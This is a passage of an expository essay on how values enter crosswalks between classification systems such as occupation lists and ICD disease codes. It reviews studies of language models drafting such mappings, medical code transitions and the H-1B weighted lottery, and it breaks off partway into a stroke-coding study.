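# Value judgments in AI-made crosswalks between classification systems

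## Crosswalks between classification systems and where values enter them

A classification system is an official or agreed set of categories, each with a code and a definition, such as a list of occupations, diseases, criminal offences or school qualifications. A crosswalk is a table that links the categories of one system, the source, to those of another, the target. Statisticians also call it a correspondence or concordance table. An immigration office needs a crosswalk to match a foreign job title to its own list of skilled occupations, and a hospital needs one to turn the terms in its clinical notes into billing codes. Compiling a crosswalk by hand takes so much labour that organisations used to do it only occasionally. Language models now draft these tables with much less labour and apply them to individual people, whose visa, benefit, treatment or licence may depend on the category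 they are assigned.

*A Unified Statistical and Computational Framework for Ex-Post Harmonisation of Aggregate Statistics* (Huang, 2024) describes the simplest form of a crosswalk as a table with one column of source codes, one column of target codes, and a row for each link. Country codes are an easy case. The international standard lists Afghanistan as AF in its two-letter codes, AFG in its three-letter codes and 004 in its numeric codes, and nobody has to think about what "Afghanistan" means to fill in the row. Most crosswalks that matter to people are harder. JobTech, part of Sweden's public employment service, maps Swedish occupations to ESCO, the European Commission's classification of occupations and skills, and reports exact matches for only 22% of the Swedish occupations.

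### The five mapping relations

Because most categories don't match exactly, a careful crosswalk labels each link with one of five mapping relations, which describe how the source category relates to the target category.

| Relation | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Source and target cover the same things | Country codes: AFG and 004 |
| Broader | The source covers all of the target, and more | Occupations: the international group "life science professionals" against the American "microbiologists" |
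| Narrower | The target covers all of the source, and more | Diagnoses: "retinal damage from type 2 diabetes" against "type 2 diabetes with eye complications" |
| Overlapping | The two share some content, and each has content of its own | Qualifications: a nursing diploma with midwifery but no psychiatric placement, against one with the placement but no midwifery |
| No counterpart | Nothing in the target system fits | Legal categories: the British "worker", who can claim the minimum wage but not unfair dismissal, in US federal law, where there are only employees and independent contractors |

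HL7's *Resource ConceptMap*, part of a widely used standard for exchanging health records, treats every mapping as one-way and states that the reverse is often true but must not be assumed. In the diabetes row, for example, every patient with retinal damage from type 2 diabetes belongs under "eye complications", but a patient under "eye complications" may have a cataract instead.

People also have to decide which relations a crosswalk can record, and they have decided differently. The codes in HL7's *ConceptMapRelationship* (2023) include equivalent, broader and narrower, along with "related to" for pairs whose exact relation is unknown. An earlier HL7 release had a separate code, "inexact", for pairs that overlap or whose boundaries are uncertain, and required the mapper to explain the inexactness in a comment. Under the 2023 list, a mapper who knows exactly how two nursing diplomas overlap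 still has to choose "related to" and record any detail about the overlap separately.

### Why the systems do not line up

Some mismatches between classification systems are problems of wording, which better definitions or a better language model would clear up. Others come from differences in purpose, which rewording can't fix. People build classifications for a purpose, as the textbook chapter *Understanding Classification* stresses, and different purposes lead them to divide things up differently. A department store puts its kitchen goods in a few aisles, while a shop that supplies restaurants may give knives a whole section, sorted by type, maker and quality of steel.

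Systems also differ in what they sort by. An occupation list that ranks jobs by the schooling they require will separate two jobs that a task-based list puts together. A single system may also use more than one principle. The International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization maintains, puts tuberculosis of the lung with infections, according to its cause, but puts most pneumonia with lung diseases, according to where it occurs in the body. A target system that sorted strictly by cause would have to split up those pneumonia cases.

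*Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star, 1999) gives the fullest account of how official categories come to be this way. It defines a classification system as a set of boxes into which people put things to do some kind of work. An ideal system would have consistent principles and boxes that do not overlap and together cover everything in its domain. Bowker and Star say no working system they have looked at meets these requirements, and they doubt that any could.

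Bowker and Star's main example is the ICD, in which they found several kinds of compromise. Some are practical. The original list had about 200 diseases because no more would fit on the large census sheets of the time. Others are compromises between experts with rival classifications. For one family of lymphomas, the tenth edition took its terms from a scheme that sought common ground among several classifications, and it warns that exact equivalence with the older terms is not always possible. Still others are moral. Whether a death counts as a stillbirth or as the death of a live infant depends on when life begins, so a statistical committee had to set a boundary based on attempted breaths and weight. Bowker and Star write that such procedures "do not resolve the moral questions involved, although they may obscure them".

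Financial interests also shape categories. Bowker and Star describe an earlier study of a health insurer's coding scheme, in which doctors wanted very fine categories so that they could bill each procedure separately, while administrators and data-entry staff wanted fewer, coarser ones. Outsiders saw only the claim forms and the codebook. Someone who later maps that codebook to another insurer's is linking the outcomes of two such disputes, usually without knowing that either took place.

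Kuhn (1990), in *The Road Since Structure*, gave a more general reason for the mismatch. He argued that the words a community uses for kinds of things obey a "no-overlap principle": two kinds may share members only if one contains the other. No dogs are also cats, for example. A community that meets a creature that doesn't fit its scheme (Kuhn mentions the duck-billed platypus) has to redraw part of the scheme rather than just add a word. For the same reason, it cannot just borrow a foreign category that partly overlaps one of its own. Kuhn's example from astronomy is "planet", which for Ptolemy included the sun and the moon but not the earth, and for Copernicus included the earth but not the sun. The two categories overlap and neither contains the other, so the Copernican statement that planets travel around the sun has no equivalent in Ptolemy's terms. Kuhn called this a local untranslatability,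 confined to the area where the two schemes differ.

He took a more everyday example from linguistics. "The cat sat on the mat" has no single French translation, because French has several words for floor coverings, including *tapis*, *paillasson* and *carpette*. For any particular mat, though, there is a correct French sentence. A model given only the source code is like a translator given only the word "mat". The patient's record or the full job description can supply the missing detail, as seeing the mat would for the translator. HL7 makes the same point about billing, where choosing the right target code may require information that the source code does not contain.

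Kuhn's remedy was to become bilingual, learning both schemes and always remembering which community one is speaking to. People want crosswalks because they are not bilingual. Kuhn's theory is also stricter than the case requires. If Bowker and Star are right, official categories often overlap even within one system. McDonough (2003), in *A Rosa multiflora by Any Other Name*, also criticises the picture of scientific kinds on which Kuhn relied. For crosswalks, it is enough that when a source category and a target category only partly overlap, anyone who treats them as the same will wrongly include some cases and wrongly exclude others.

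### Mistakes, conventions and value judgments

Not every mapping decision involves a value judgment. If a table pairs Albania with the code AFG, that is a factual mistake that anyone can correct by checking the standard. The same is true when a model outputs a code that does not exist in the target system.

Other decisions have no correct answer but still have to be made. For example, librarians have to shelve a book on two subjects in one place. *Understanding Classification* mentions a rule that a book treating both subjects equally goes under the one that comes first in the book. This rule is a convention, because choosing the second subject would work just as well if everyone did it.

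A value judgment is a choice that knowing all the facts would not settle, because it depends on the purpose served or on whose loss matters more. The US Department of Labor counts people without jobs as unemployed only if they have actively looked for work in the past month. People who have given up looking go into another category, "discouraged worker". Suppose a mapper has to move these figures into a system with only two categories for people without jobs, "unemployed" and "outside the labour force", and a national fund pays regions according to their unemployment. The mapper may know how many discouraged workers there are and why they stopped looking, and still not know which category to use. The choice affects whether money goes to the regions where people have given up looking or to other regions.

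These cases differ in whether a fully informed mapper would still have to choose, and whether the choice moves benefits or burdens between people. Full information would settle the Albanian row. The mapper would still have to choose a library rule, but hardly anyone gains or loses by that choice. The mapper would also have to choose how to classify the discouraged workers, and that choice does move benefits or burdens between people.

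The answers depend on how the crosswalk is used and who has already decided where a category belongs. In a historian's chart, where to put discouraged workers is largely a matter of convention, provided the caption explains the choice. If the law behind the fund specifies the category, the legislators have already made the value judgment, and the mapper only has to read the law correctly.

Bowker and Star would probably object to the middle category. In their view, every standard favours some point of view and silences another, and they include even VHS's victory over Betamax videotape among the choices that look ethically neutral but may not be. They have a point, since a shelving rule affects which books people come across. But if every choice counts as a value judgment, the label no longer helps anyone decide which rows to recheck. Whether identifiable people gain or lose is a reasonable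 test, so long as somebody looks for those people. In the insurer's case, outsiders would have had trouble seeing who lost.

### Being sure enough

Real mappers are not fully informed, and this lets values in by a second route. The philosopher Rudner gave the classic argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Scientists accept or reject hypotheses, but no evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad, ethically, it would be to be wrong. In Rudner's example, we would want far more certainty that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Statistical tests require the same judgment, because someone has to pick the cut-off. Rudner quoted a textbook of the day which said that the usual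 levels, such as 5% and 1%, had become established without any rigid theoretical justification.

"This foreign diploma is equivalent to ours" is a hypothesis of the same kind. A regulator might reasonably demand stronger evidence for an anaesthetist's diploma than for a hairdresser's, and a formula can derive the required certainty from how bad each of the two possible errors would be. For the value judgment test, a fully informed mapper is someone who has all the available evidence, the exact odds of error and a full account of what each error would lead to. The mapper can't be someone who knows everything, because that person would have no doubts and so no need for a cut-off. A fully informed mapper would still have to decide whether it is worse to turn away a competent nurse, which harms the nurse, or to license an incompetent one, which harms patients.

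Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting hypotheses would require value judgments and concluded that scientists should not accept them at all. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. The probability may be high enough for a vet inoculating a pet monkey but too low for a doctor inoculating a child. The hypothesis does not specify who will use the vaccine, so no single verdict can serve both. If scientists always applied the strictest standard, the vet would throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. Jeffrey proposed that scientists report the probability and leave the decision to each user, or else make a separate decision for each use.

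Rudner anticipated this reply. He said that to report a probability of 0.9 is to accept a hypothesis about the probability, which raises the same problem again. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses of that sort either, but he conceded that the objection was weighty and that his own view had other difficulties. His view needs a satisfactory theory of probability, and it looks nothing like ordinary science, since physics books print Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. She argues that these scientists must make value judgments for practical reasons.

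Whoever publishes a crosswalk is closer to Steele's adviser than to Jeffrey's scientist. A two-column table has no place for a probability, so by including a row the publisher accepts that link on behalf of every later user, whatever their purpose. Jeffrey's argument is therefore a good argument against the all-purpose crosswalk. HL7 reaches much the same conclusion from practice, holding that a mapping is meant only for a particular use. When a hospital translates clinical terms into ICD codes for data analysis, a fairly general category is often the right target, whereas a payer may insist on the most specific code available. A model could add a column of probabilities and leave the decision to the user, as Jeffrey wanted, but an official processing many applications would still need one code for each, so someone would have to set a cut-off.

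### The steps of an AI mapping

The European Commission has described how it linked ESCO to O*NET, the US Labor Department's occupation database. For each American occupation, a language model compared job titles and descriptions and proposed the ten most similar European ones. Staff then decided whether each pair was an exact, narrower, broader or close match. A second person checked the decision, a third stepped in if they disagreed, and the American side reviewed the results. The best model ranked the exact match first in 85% of cases. The Commission did this work in 2021 and 2022, with models that are now old. A current language model can attempt every stage, including those the Commission left to people.

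Adding the stages that come after the table exists gives seven steps, each with a choice in it.

1. Find candidates. The model draws up a short list of target categories, and someone has to choose how long the list is and which texts to search, because a category that misses the list cannot be the answer later.
2. Judge likeness. The choice is the equivalence criterion, the respect in which two categories must be alike, such as tasks, skill level or legal effect.
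3. Choose a relation. Here the choice is how much difference to tolerate before "same" becomes "overlapping", and when to admit that nothing fits.
4. Divide the category. If one source category goes to several targets, each target gets a mapping weight, its share of the source, and the choice is how to set the shares. An example of Huang's splits joint figures for Belgium and Luxembourg half and half.
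5. Decide whether the evidence suffices. This is Rudner's choice, which of two errors to risk.
6. Code cases. Coding means assigning a single case, such as a patient's record or a job description, to a category, and when a case fits two of them the choice is who gets the benefit of the doubt.
7. Report. The last choice is how much of the earlier ones to show.

A crosswalk can depend on hidden choices, which its output does not state. R-bloggers' *The boring part first* (2026) builds a crosswalk from American occupation codes to those of Australia and New Zealand, partly through the Commission's table. According to comments in the program, it drops a few rows that have only a three-digit international code, which is too coarse to place, and it uses direct links except for the 84 groups that have none, where it uses narrower occupations instead. Someone who opened only a finished list of code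 pairs would see neither decision.

People who build crosswalks by hand also make many judgments that are hard to trace. Huang cites a study of robots and Danish workers whose author had to link two versions of Denmark's occupation codes without an official table. He combined several published tables with links he inferred from changes in workers' recorded job codes. His detailed notes appear only in a separate document on his website, not in the paper or its appendix. A language model that returns only a target code leaves no record of how it chose that code.

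## How a model decides that two categories are alike

A mapper needs an equivalence criterion, which is a rule for deciding which similarities make two categories alike. Two jobs can involve the same tasks but require different licences, or require the same degree but pay very differently. A careful team writes its criterion down before it starts. People who ask a language model for a code often don't specify a criterion. The model still returns a code, because any method of choosing one favours some similarities over others.

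A model can recall a code from memory, compare embeddings (lists of numbers that represent texts), or judge pairs of categories it is given. Researchers have tried all three methods on occupations.

### Recalling a code from memory

The simplest method is to give the model a job title and ask for the official code. Achananuparp and Lim (2025), in *A Multi-Stage Framework with Taxonomy-Guided Reasoning for Occupation Classification*, tested how much of the American occupation list, O*NET-SOC, seven models had memorised by October 2024. The list has 1,016 specific occupations, each with an eight-digit code. Given an exact official title, GPT-4o produced the right code 91% of the time, while Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, did so 8% of the time. Both did better when they had to give only the first two digits, which stand for a broad group of occupations.

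Real job titles are much harder to classify. Achananuparp and Lim took 11,920 of them from American online résumés, each with the employer's name, and gave them to five of the cheaper models. From memory, the models put between 4% and 50% of the jobs in the right occupation. When the researchers added a search of the official list and had the model rank the results, the best score rose to 81%. Nobody had coded these résumés by hand, so GPT-4o chose the reference answers from those the various methods had proposed. The 81% therefore partly measures agreement with GPT-4o, whose choices matched a human's on about 82 of 100 test records.

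Larger and newer models have also failed to recall occupation codes accurately. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title*, analysed 752.6 million Chinese job ads and first had to assign each one to a standard occupation. They asked six frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to produce official codes from memory, and the models gave invented or mismatched codes for 80 to 100% of the titles. Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to the task rather than to any one model. Chinese ad titles mix the occupation with the industry, the perks and sometimes a slogan, as in "Health-checkup client manager (weekends off)".

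Later models may recall more codes, but users still would not know which criterion lay behind a match. Achananuparp and Lim cite earlier research which found that language models memorise facts mainly from patterns that recur often in their training text. If that holds for occupation codes, a model that relies on recall matches by common usage. It links a job title to the code that usually went with such titles in the countries, years and versions of the list that made up most of the text. That works for a typical job, but someone with a familiar title and unusual duties gets the code that usually goes with the title.

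Errors of this kind can carry over into research. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Career Mobility Analysis* (Achananuparp, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that the occupation codes supplied with a large American résumé dataset were only 63% accurate. The researchers recoded the jobs with a language model before studying 228,710 careers, and concluded that women and Black graduates gained less from changing jobs than men and white graduates did. Part of their analysis separates people who changed occupation from people who only changed employer, and a wrong code can put someone in the wrong group.

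### Comparing embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a list of several hundred numbers, arranged so that texts used in similar ways get similar lists. To find a match for a source category, a program compares its list with the list for every target category and picks the closest. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists, and |a| is the length of a, the square root of a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ². If each list is an arrow, the formula gives the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, regardless of their lengths. The result is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

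Chen and colleagues found that this method followed the vocabulary of the industry and missed the core of the job. It filed the health-checkup client manager, who sells, next to clinical-laboratory physicians instead of sales agents. A toy version with two numbers per text shows how that can happen. Suppose the first number stands for medical content and the second for selling:

- client manager (0.8, 0.6)
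- laboratory physician (1, 0)
- sales agent (0, 1)

The client manager's similarity is 0.8 to the physician and 0.6 to the sales agent, so the physician is the closer match. Doubling the weight of selling changes the client manager's numbers to (0.8, 1.2) and the similarities to 0.55 and 0.83. The sales agent is now the closer match, though the job itself is the same. In a real embedding, the numbers don't have such clear labels, and training fixed their weights long before anyone considered using the model to match job codes.

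Using embeddings therefore means comparing categories by their wording and subject matter. Similar descriptions often indicate similar work, since people tend to describe similar work in similar words. But this criterion fails for jobs like the client manager's, in which someone does one kind of work in an industry known for another.

The result also depends on whether the program compares titles, official descriptions or, as in *Enhancing Job Matching* (2025), complete job descriptions. Achananuparp and Lim tried their search with titles and codes alone, then added the official descriptions and the model's written reasons. With the fuller texts, Llama 3 8B rose from 54% to 76% and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 77% to 81%. A mapper who supplies only titles is matching occupations largely by name, even if they meant to use another criterion.

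Cosine similarity also gives the same number whether "biologist" is compared with "microbiologist" or the other way around, so it can't show which category is broader. Someone has to determine the mapping relation by other means.

### Asking a model to judge pairs

A language model can also read two categories and rate how alike they are. *Can Large Language Models Advance Crosswalks?* (Ma, Huang and Haensch, 2025) tests this on two versions of Denmark's occupation codes, the same two for which the study of robots and Danish workers needed its own crosswalk. The older version has 570 codes at the most detailed level and the newer one has 559. Statistics Denmark has published a partial table of 332 pairs that it considers equivalent, which leaves at least 238 older codes with no official match.

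Ma and colleagues worked in two rounds. In the first, they paired every older code with every newer one, about 319,000 pairs, and asked the model to rate each pair on a five-point scale from "extremely similar" to "not similar at all". They kept the pairs in the top two grades as candidates. If an older code had no candidates, they recorded it as unmatched. In the second round, they showed the model each older code with its candidates and asked it to choose one.

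They ran this with four small open models and scored the results against the 332 official pairs. They used F1, which combines the share of a model's links that were correct with the share of the official pairs it found. For comparison, they ran a plain embedding search.

| Method | F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.3 |
| Embedding search | 57.1 |
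| Mistral 7B | 40.6 |

Three of the four models beat the embeddings, though none came close to reproducing the official table. Using different models for the two rounds did no better than using the best single model. Every combination that included Mistral scored between 45 and 55.

The models also disagreed with one another. Ma and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The values ranged from 0.33 to 0.56, and even the two best models, Qwen and Gemma, reached only 0.56. Some of this disagreement must be error, since the models often missed the official answer. Some may come from different readings of "similar", but the experiment can't separate the two.

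The test was also fairly easy. The two lists come from the same country and are in the same language, and only the 332 pairs that Statistics Denmark considered equivalent were scored. The score left out the remaining codes, where a mapper would probably need more judgment.

Ma and colleagues settled several questions when they worded their prompts. They asked for similarity "in terms of tasks, skills, and responsibilities", which is a sensible criterion for labour statistics but leaves out pay, licences and formal education. It also has no rule for cases where the three conflict, such as two jobs with the same tasks and very different responsibilities. Because the prompts contained only the occupations' names, the models had to fill in the tasks from what they had learned about such names, which reintroduced common usage, the criterion behind recall.

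Other choices concern the form of the answer. Ma and colleagues decided how much difference to tolerate when they kept "very similar" pairs and dropped "moderately similar" ones. They also told the model to select only one match, so if the newer list splits an old occupation in two, one half drops out of the crosswalk. Other mappers keep all the links and give each a mapping weight, as *The Delegation Divide* (2026) does in linking American codes to international ones. Ma and colleagues asked only for the letter of the chosen option, so the output contains no reasons for a reviewer to check. They describe their method as a way to assist experts, who would validate and refine the links.

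### A written rule about likeness

The Danish experiment used models with seven to nine billion parameters, released in 2023 and 2024. Chen and colleagues used far stronger models for their Chinese job ads, and their results suggest that giving a model the official list matters a great deal. The models that failed were working from memory, without the list. When the researchers searched the official list first and had a model choose from the results, the model made no errors on their hand-labelled sample of titles. Putting the entire list in the prompt also worked well. But using either method on every title would have cost about 9.7 million yuan per 100 million titles.

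The researchers therefore stopped classifying job titles and classified categories. Recruitment platforms sort their hundreds of millions of ads into thousands of detailed categories, such as "Internet/AI > back-end development > .NET". Claude Opus 4.6 mapped each category once to the American list, to China's official classification and to the researchers' own working list of 1,267 occupations. It mapped the .NET category to "software developers" in the American list, so every ad in that category, whether for a "senior .NET engineer" or "C# back-end", received the same code. For ads without a platform category, the researchers used an embedding search, which chose a code by a vote among the most similar labelled titles.

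Coding job ads by their platform category is inexpensive and consistent, and anyone can look up the judgment behind a code. But platforms draw up their categories to help employers and applicants find each other, so the crosswalk inherits distinctions that suit that purpose. One doubtful judgment about a category also affects every ad filed under it. Chen and colleagues note that the remaining errors are concentrated where the platform's category is wrong or missing.

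In a later step, they wrote their criterion down. They wanted a catalogue of the tasks and requirements that employers mention, and employers phrase the same thing in hundreds of ways. Claude Opus 4.6 judged about 520,000 pairs of such phrases and gave each pair one of three labels:

- SAME, if the two phrases have the same core object and action and differ only on the surface.
- LOOSE, if one is slightly wider but they can be merged for the analysis.
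- NO, if they share only generic words, as "equipment maintenance" and "client maintenance" do.

The instructions told the model to ignore generic verbs such as "support", to judge by the core nouns and verbs, and to answer NO when in doubt. The phrases being compared are much smaller than occupations, but the same kind of rule could be used for an occupation crosswalk. The rule states how two items must be alike, lists what to disregard, gives an example of a false match and settles doubtful cases. The Danish prompts did only the first of these.

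Chen and colleagues keep doubtful cases as separate entries because they can merge two entries later if they turn out to be the same. Once different things are mixed in one entry, separating them means judging the pairs again. This is a good reason for a research catalogue, but it would be a weaker one if somebody lost a job because two entries weren't matched. The LOOSE label also depends on purpose, since it covers phrases that are close enough "for analysis".

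Merging phrases after the model has judged them can loosen a strict rule. The researchers merged all phrases connected by SAME or LOOSE links, directly or through other phrases. Suppose a model links "draft contracts" to "prepare contracts", "prepare contracts" to "prepare contract files", and "prepare contract files" to "file contracts". Drafting and filing then end up in one entry, although the model never judged them alike. Merging put 797 different wordings in the entry for "maintain client relationships". Chen and colleagues checked a sample of the judgments, and they state that such checks can show whether the model followed the rule but not whether the rule's boundaries are right.

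### One accountant, four codes

The choice of criterion matters because tasks, skill, licences and pay don't always go together, as Chen and colleagues' main example shows. In China, an accountant at a small trading company records receipts, reconciles accounts and closes the books each month. An accountant at a listed company does tax planning, prepares reports for regulators and the board, and needs a certified accountant's licence. China's official classification puts both in one occupation. In the job ads, bookkeeping makes up 68% of the tasks mentioned for the worst-paid accountants and 49% for the best-paid. The share of ads that ask for the intermediate accounting certificate rises from 1.9% in low wage bands to a peak of 14.1%.

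In an invented example, the source category "accountant" has members who mostly keep the books, hold a bachelor's degree, need a state licence and earn about $42,000. The target system has four categories where "accountant" might belong.

| Target category | Main tasks | Usual education | Licence | Typical pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Bookkeeper | Recording receipts, reconciling accounts | Secondary school | None | $32,000 |
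| 20 Payroll and tax assistant | Payroll, simple tax returns | Two-year diploma | None | $42,000 |
| 30 Financial analyst | Forecasts, reports to managers | Bachelor's degree | None | $65,000 |
| 40 Certified accountant | Audits, signed statutory reports | Master's degree | Required | $85,000 |

A mapper who matches on tasks chooses code 10. Matching on skill level, measured here by education, gives 30, matching on licence gives 40, and matching on pay gives 20. The facts about the source category are the same each time. An embedding of the bare titles would probably favour 40 because of the shared word "accountant". The Danish prompt combines tasks and skills, so a model using it would have no clear basis for choosing between 10 and 30.

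Each answer suits a different user. An economist studying which work software can take over needs the match on tasks, an agency planning university places needs the one on education, and a regulator checking who may sign a company's accounts needs the one on the licence. Choosing the criterion is a value judgment whenever people's interests depend on the code, although finding the right row after that is a factual matter. A bookkeeper from the source country who applies for a job reserved for category 40 gains from a match on the licence, while the companies whose accounts she would then audit might prefer a match on tasks.

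### When a near miss is good enough

How much a wrong code matters also depends on its use. In *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues (2026) coded 36,062 real job descriptions so that researchers could estimate what workers were exposed to, such as welding fumes or silica dust. Their program looks up definitions and examples in the official coding index and has a language model choose among the results, which ties the criterion for a match to the index's own definitions. It gave the same detailed code as the human coders for 42.6% of the jobs. For comparison, human coders agreed with one another on only 51 to 56%. Langezaal and colleagues point out that most job descriptions, which are often two to four words long, have no single correct code.

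They then fed the codes into two job-exposure matrices, tables that estimate the exposures in each occupation, and the resulting exposures were right in 89.9 to 98.6% of cases. Many of the program's "wrong" occupations evidently involve the same hazards as the right ones. Part of the high figure may come from jobs with no exposure to a given hazard, which are easy to get right. Still, for this purpose two occupations are alike if they expose workers to the same things, and by that criterion the program did far better than 42.6%.

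### Occupation codes and the H-1B lottery

The American H-1B visa lets employers hire foreign workers for jobs that normally require at least a bachelor's degree in a specific field. Congress limits new visas to 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with a master's or higher degree from an American university, and the government holds a lottery in years of high demand. Under the Department of Homeland Security's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025), in force since 27 February 2026, a worker's chances depend on an occupation code, because official statistics list four wage levels for each occupation and area. Workers are entered in the lottery four times if their offered pay reaches level IV, three times for level III, twice for level II and once for level I. The National Law Review reports that employers must give the occupation code, wage level and place of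 work when they register.

Suppose an employer offers $115,000 for a job that fits two occupations about equally well. In the first, level III starts at $110,000 and level IV at $130,000, so the worker gets three entries. In the second, level II starts at $110,000 and level III at $135,000, so the worker gets two. If each entry had an independent one-in-five chance of being drawn, three entries would give a 49% chance of selection and two would give 36%. The number of visas is fixed, so raising this worker's chance slightly lowers everyone else's.

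An employer who asks a model for the code gets one of the two, and the model's criterion affects the odds. Matching on pay tends to put well-paid jobs in well-paid occupations, where the same salary reaches a lower wage level. That works against the rule's stated aim of favouring higher-skilled and higher-paid workers. Matching on tasks avoids this problem but doesn't settle which code to give a job whose tasks belong to both occupations. Employers also have a reason to prefer whichever plausible code has the lower wage levels. The department's response to public comments on the rule includes the heading "Potential SOC Code Manipulation" (SOC is the American occupation classification).

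The government completed the first weighted selection on 31 March 2026, according to the National Law Review. Hindustan Times' *H-1B, green card applicants may face potential wage hikes* (12 November 2026) reported that a Labor Department proposal to raise the wage benchmarks at all four levels had gone to federal review. If the proposal takes effect, the same salary under the same occupation code could fall to a lower level and receive fewer entries.

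## Categories with no exact counterpart

An equivalence criterion helps a mapper find the closest category in the target system, but that category may still leave out part of the source category or add something to it. The best-documented cases come from medicine, because hospitals have to change codes whenever their country adopts a new edition of the ICD. On 1 October 2015, the United States switched from its version of the ninth edition to that of the tenth, and the number of diagnosis codes rose from about 14,500 to about 70,000. *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10* cites a study of bills from Illinois Medicaid, the state's public insurance programme for people on low incomes. In that study, 36% of the mappings from old diagnosis codes to new ones were ambiguous or complex.

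### Five options and who bears the loss

A mapper who can't find an exact counterpart can choose a broader category, choose a narrower one, use an "other" category, combine several codes, or record that nothing matches. CDC's *Diagnosis Code Set General Equivalence Mappings* (2018), the American public health agency's guide to its official mapping tables, has examples of all five.

Choosing a broader category keeps the record true but loses detail. The old American codes for shock after an induced abortion distinguished legal abortions from illegal ones, and the new codes don't. Every patient still fits the new category, but researchers can no longer count how many women went into shock after an illegal abortion. This may harm future patients if nobody notices a danger that the old figures would have revealed. However, a woman who had an illegal abortion may be better off with a record that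 doesn't mention a crime.

Mapping to a narrower category can add detail that nobody recorded. The old code for microscopic hematuria, blood in the urine that only a microscope reveals, corresponds to three new codes: one for a benign form, one for a form without symptoms and one for everything else. CDC points out that the old code doesn't contain the detail needed to choose among them. If a mapper assigns every patient the benign code, a doctor who reads the record later may see no reason to investigate, which puts the patient at risk.

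"Other" categories are less safe than they seem, because their contents depend on which conditions the rest of the list names. The old codes named five sites for stress fractures, including the pelvis and the thigh bone, and put every remaining bone under "other". Two systems can each have an "other" category for the same kind of infection, but the categories cover different infections if one system lists more of them separately. An insurer can still process a claim coded as "other", but nobody can pick out patients with a particular rare condition from the rest, which makes it harder for those patients to show that they need research or a specialist clinic.

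Combining codes can preserve most of a category's meaning. The new code for severe sepsis with septic shock corresponds to two old codes, one for the sepsis and one for the shock. This works only if the software keeps the pair together. An analyst who counts codes instead of patients will count each of these patients twice, and a database with room for only one diagnosis will lose one of the two codes.

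Replacing one old code with a combination of new ones can also require guesses. The old code for the traumatic loss of both feet didn't specify whether each amputation was complete or partial. The new system has separate codes for complete and partial amputation of each foot, which makes four possible pairs. For analysts without access to the medical records, CDC suggests writing down a consistent rule, such as always using the codes for partial amputation. Under that rule, people who completely lost both feet would be missing from the count of complete amputations, and a programme that used the count to order artificial feet would order too few.

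Finally, the mapper can record that a code has no match. The new codes cover underdosing, when a patient takes less of a drug than prescribed, and the old ones have no equivalent. Leaving these patients unmatched avoids misclassifying them, but they disappear from any table that uses the old codes unless someone reports how many there were.

Choosing between a poor match and no match is a value judgment when it affects what happens to a patient. A researcher can simply report a missing match in a table, but an empty field on an insurance claim may mean that the patient has to pay.

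### How official medical crosswalks handle mismatches

CDC's tables, the General Equivalence Mappings or GEMs, come as two files, one for each direction. Each row pairs a source code with a possible target code and ends in five digits. The first three are flags, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- "Approximate" means that the target doesn't have the same essential meaning as the source.
- "No map" means that the source code has no counterpart.
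- "Combination" means that the user needs more than one target code.

The last two digits show which rows belong together. For severe sepsis with septic shock, the rows end in 10111 and 10112, so the user can see that the match is approximate and requires both codes.

Most entries are flagged as approximate. The flag doesn't show whether the target category is broader or narrower than the source category, so users have to work that out from the definitions.

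CDC warns that "GEMs are not crosswalks". These tables list the plausible targets for each code, and each organisation is supposed to choose among them based on what its own map is for. The new code for toxic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by a poison, has three possible counterparts among the old codes. CDC suggests choosing the one with the closest description or the one hospitals recorded most often. If the map feeds software that checks whether a treatment was medically necessary, any of the three will do, as long as the software handles them the same way.

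American officials also published a table with these choices already made. *Mapping Different Versions of the International Classification of Diseases*, by Ahmed, Nouredanesh and colleagues, describes these "reimbursement mappings" as one-to-one links intended to keep payments neutral between the two editions. That is a reasonable aim for an agency that pays hospitals, but a researcher who used the table to count diseases would be relying on links that officials chose partly for their effect on payments.

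Researchers don't always explain how they dealt with mismatches. Ahmed and colleagues reviewed 25 studies that mapped one version of the ICD to another, and only 36% took two or more steps to limit the loss of information. Two of the studies didn't report how they handled codes that had several counterparts or none, and one excluded such codes.

The map from SNOMED CT, a detailed vocabulary for clinical notes, to the American ICD-10 codes leaves many choices until the patient's record is available. SNOMED International's *Mapping SNOMED CT to ICD-10-CM Technical Specifications* (2025) describes a series of rules that software checks in order, using the patient's age, gender and other recorded conditions. If the record lacks a detail needed to choose between two codes, the software prompts the doctor for it. Answering these prompts takes doctors' time, and the method can't help an analyst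 who has only a file of old codes.

The World Health Organization (WHO) supplies tables between ICD-10 and ICD-11, the newest edition. *ICD-11 and diabetes* notes that these tables don't cover everything and cites a Canadian assessment of more than 100 national health indicators. Most of the indicators had an equivalent in ICD-11, but some kept their detail only if the mapper combined codes. Other conditions matched only an entry in the Foundation, the large database behind ICD-11. These conditions had no code of their own that a country could report, so patients who have them can't appear under the matching entry in national statistics.

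### A map that lost 93% of strokes

The US Food and Drug Administration monitors the safety of drugs through the Sentinel System, which draws on the records of many health insurers. Woodworth, Panozzo and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of ICD-10-CM Transition*, used it to measure rates of ischemic stroke, the kind that a blocked artery causes, before and after the change of codes. They started with ten old codes for such strokes and compared three ways of choosing the new ones:

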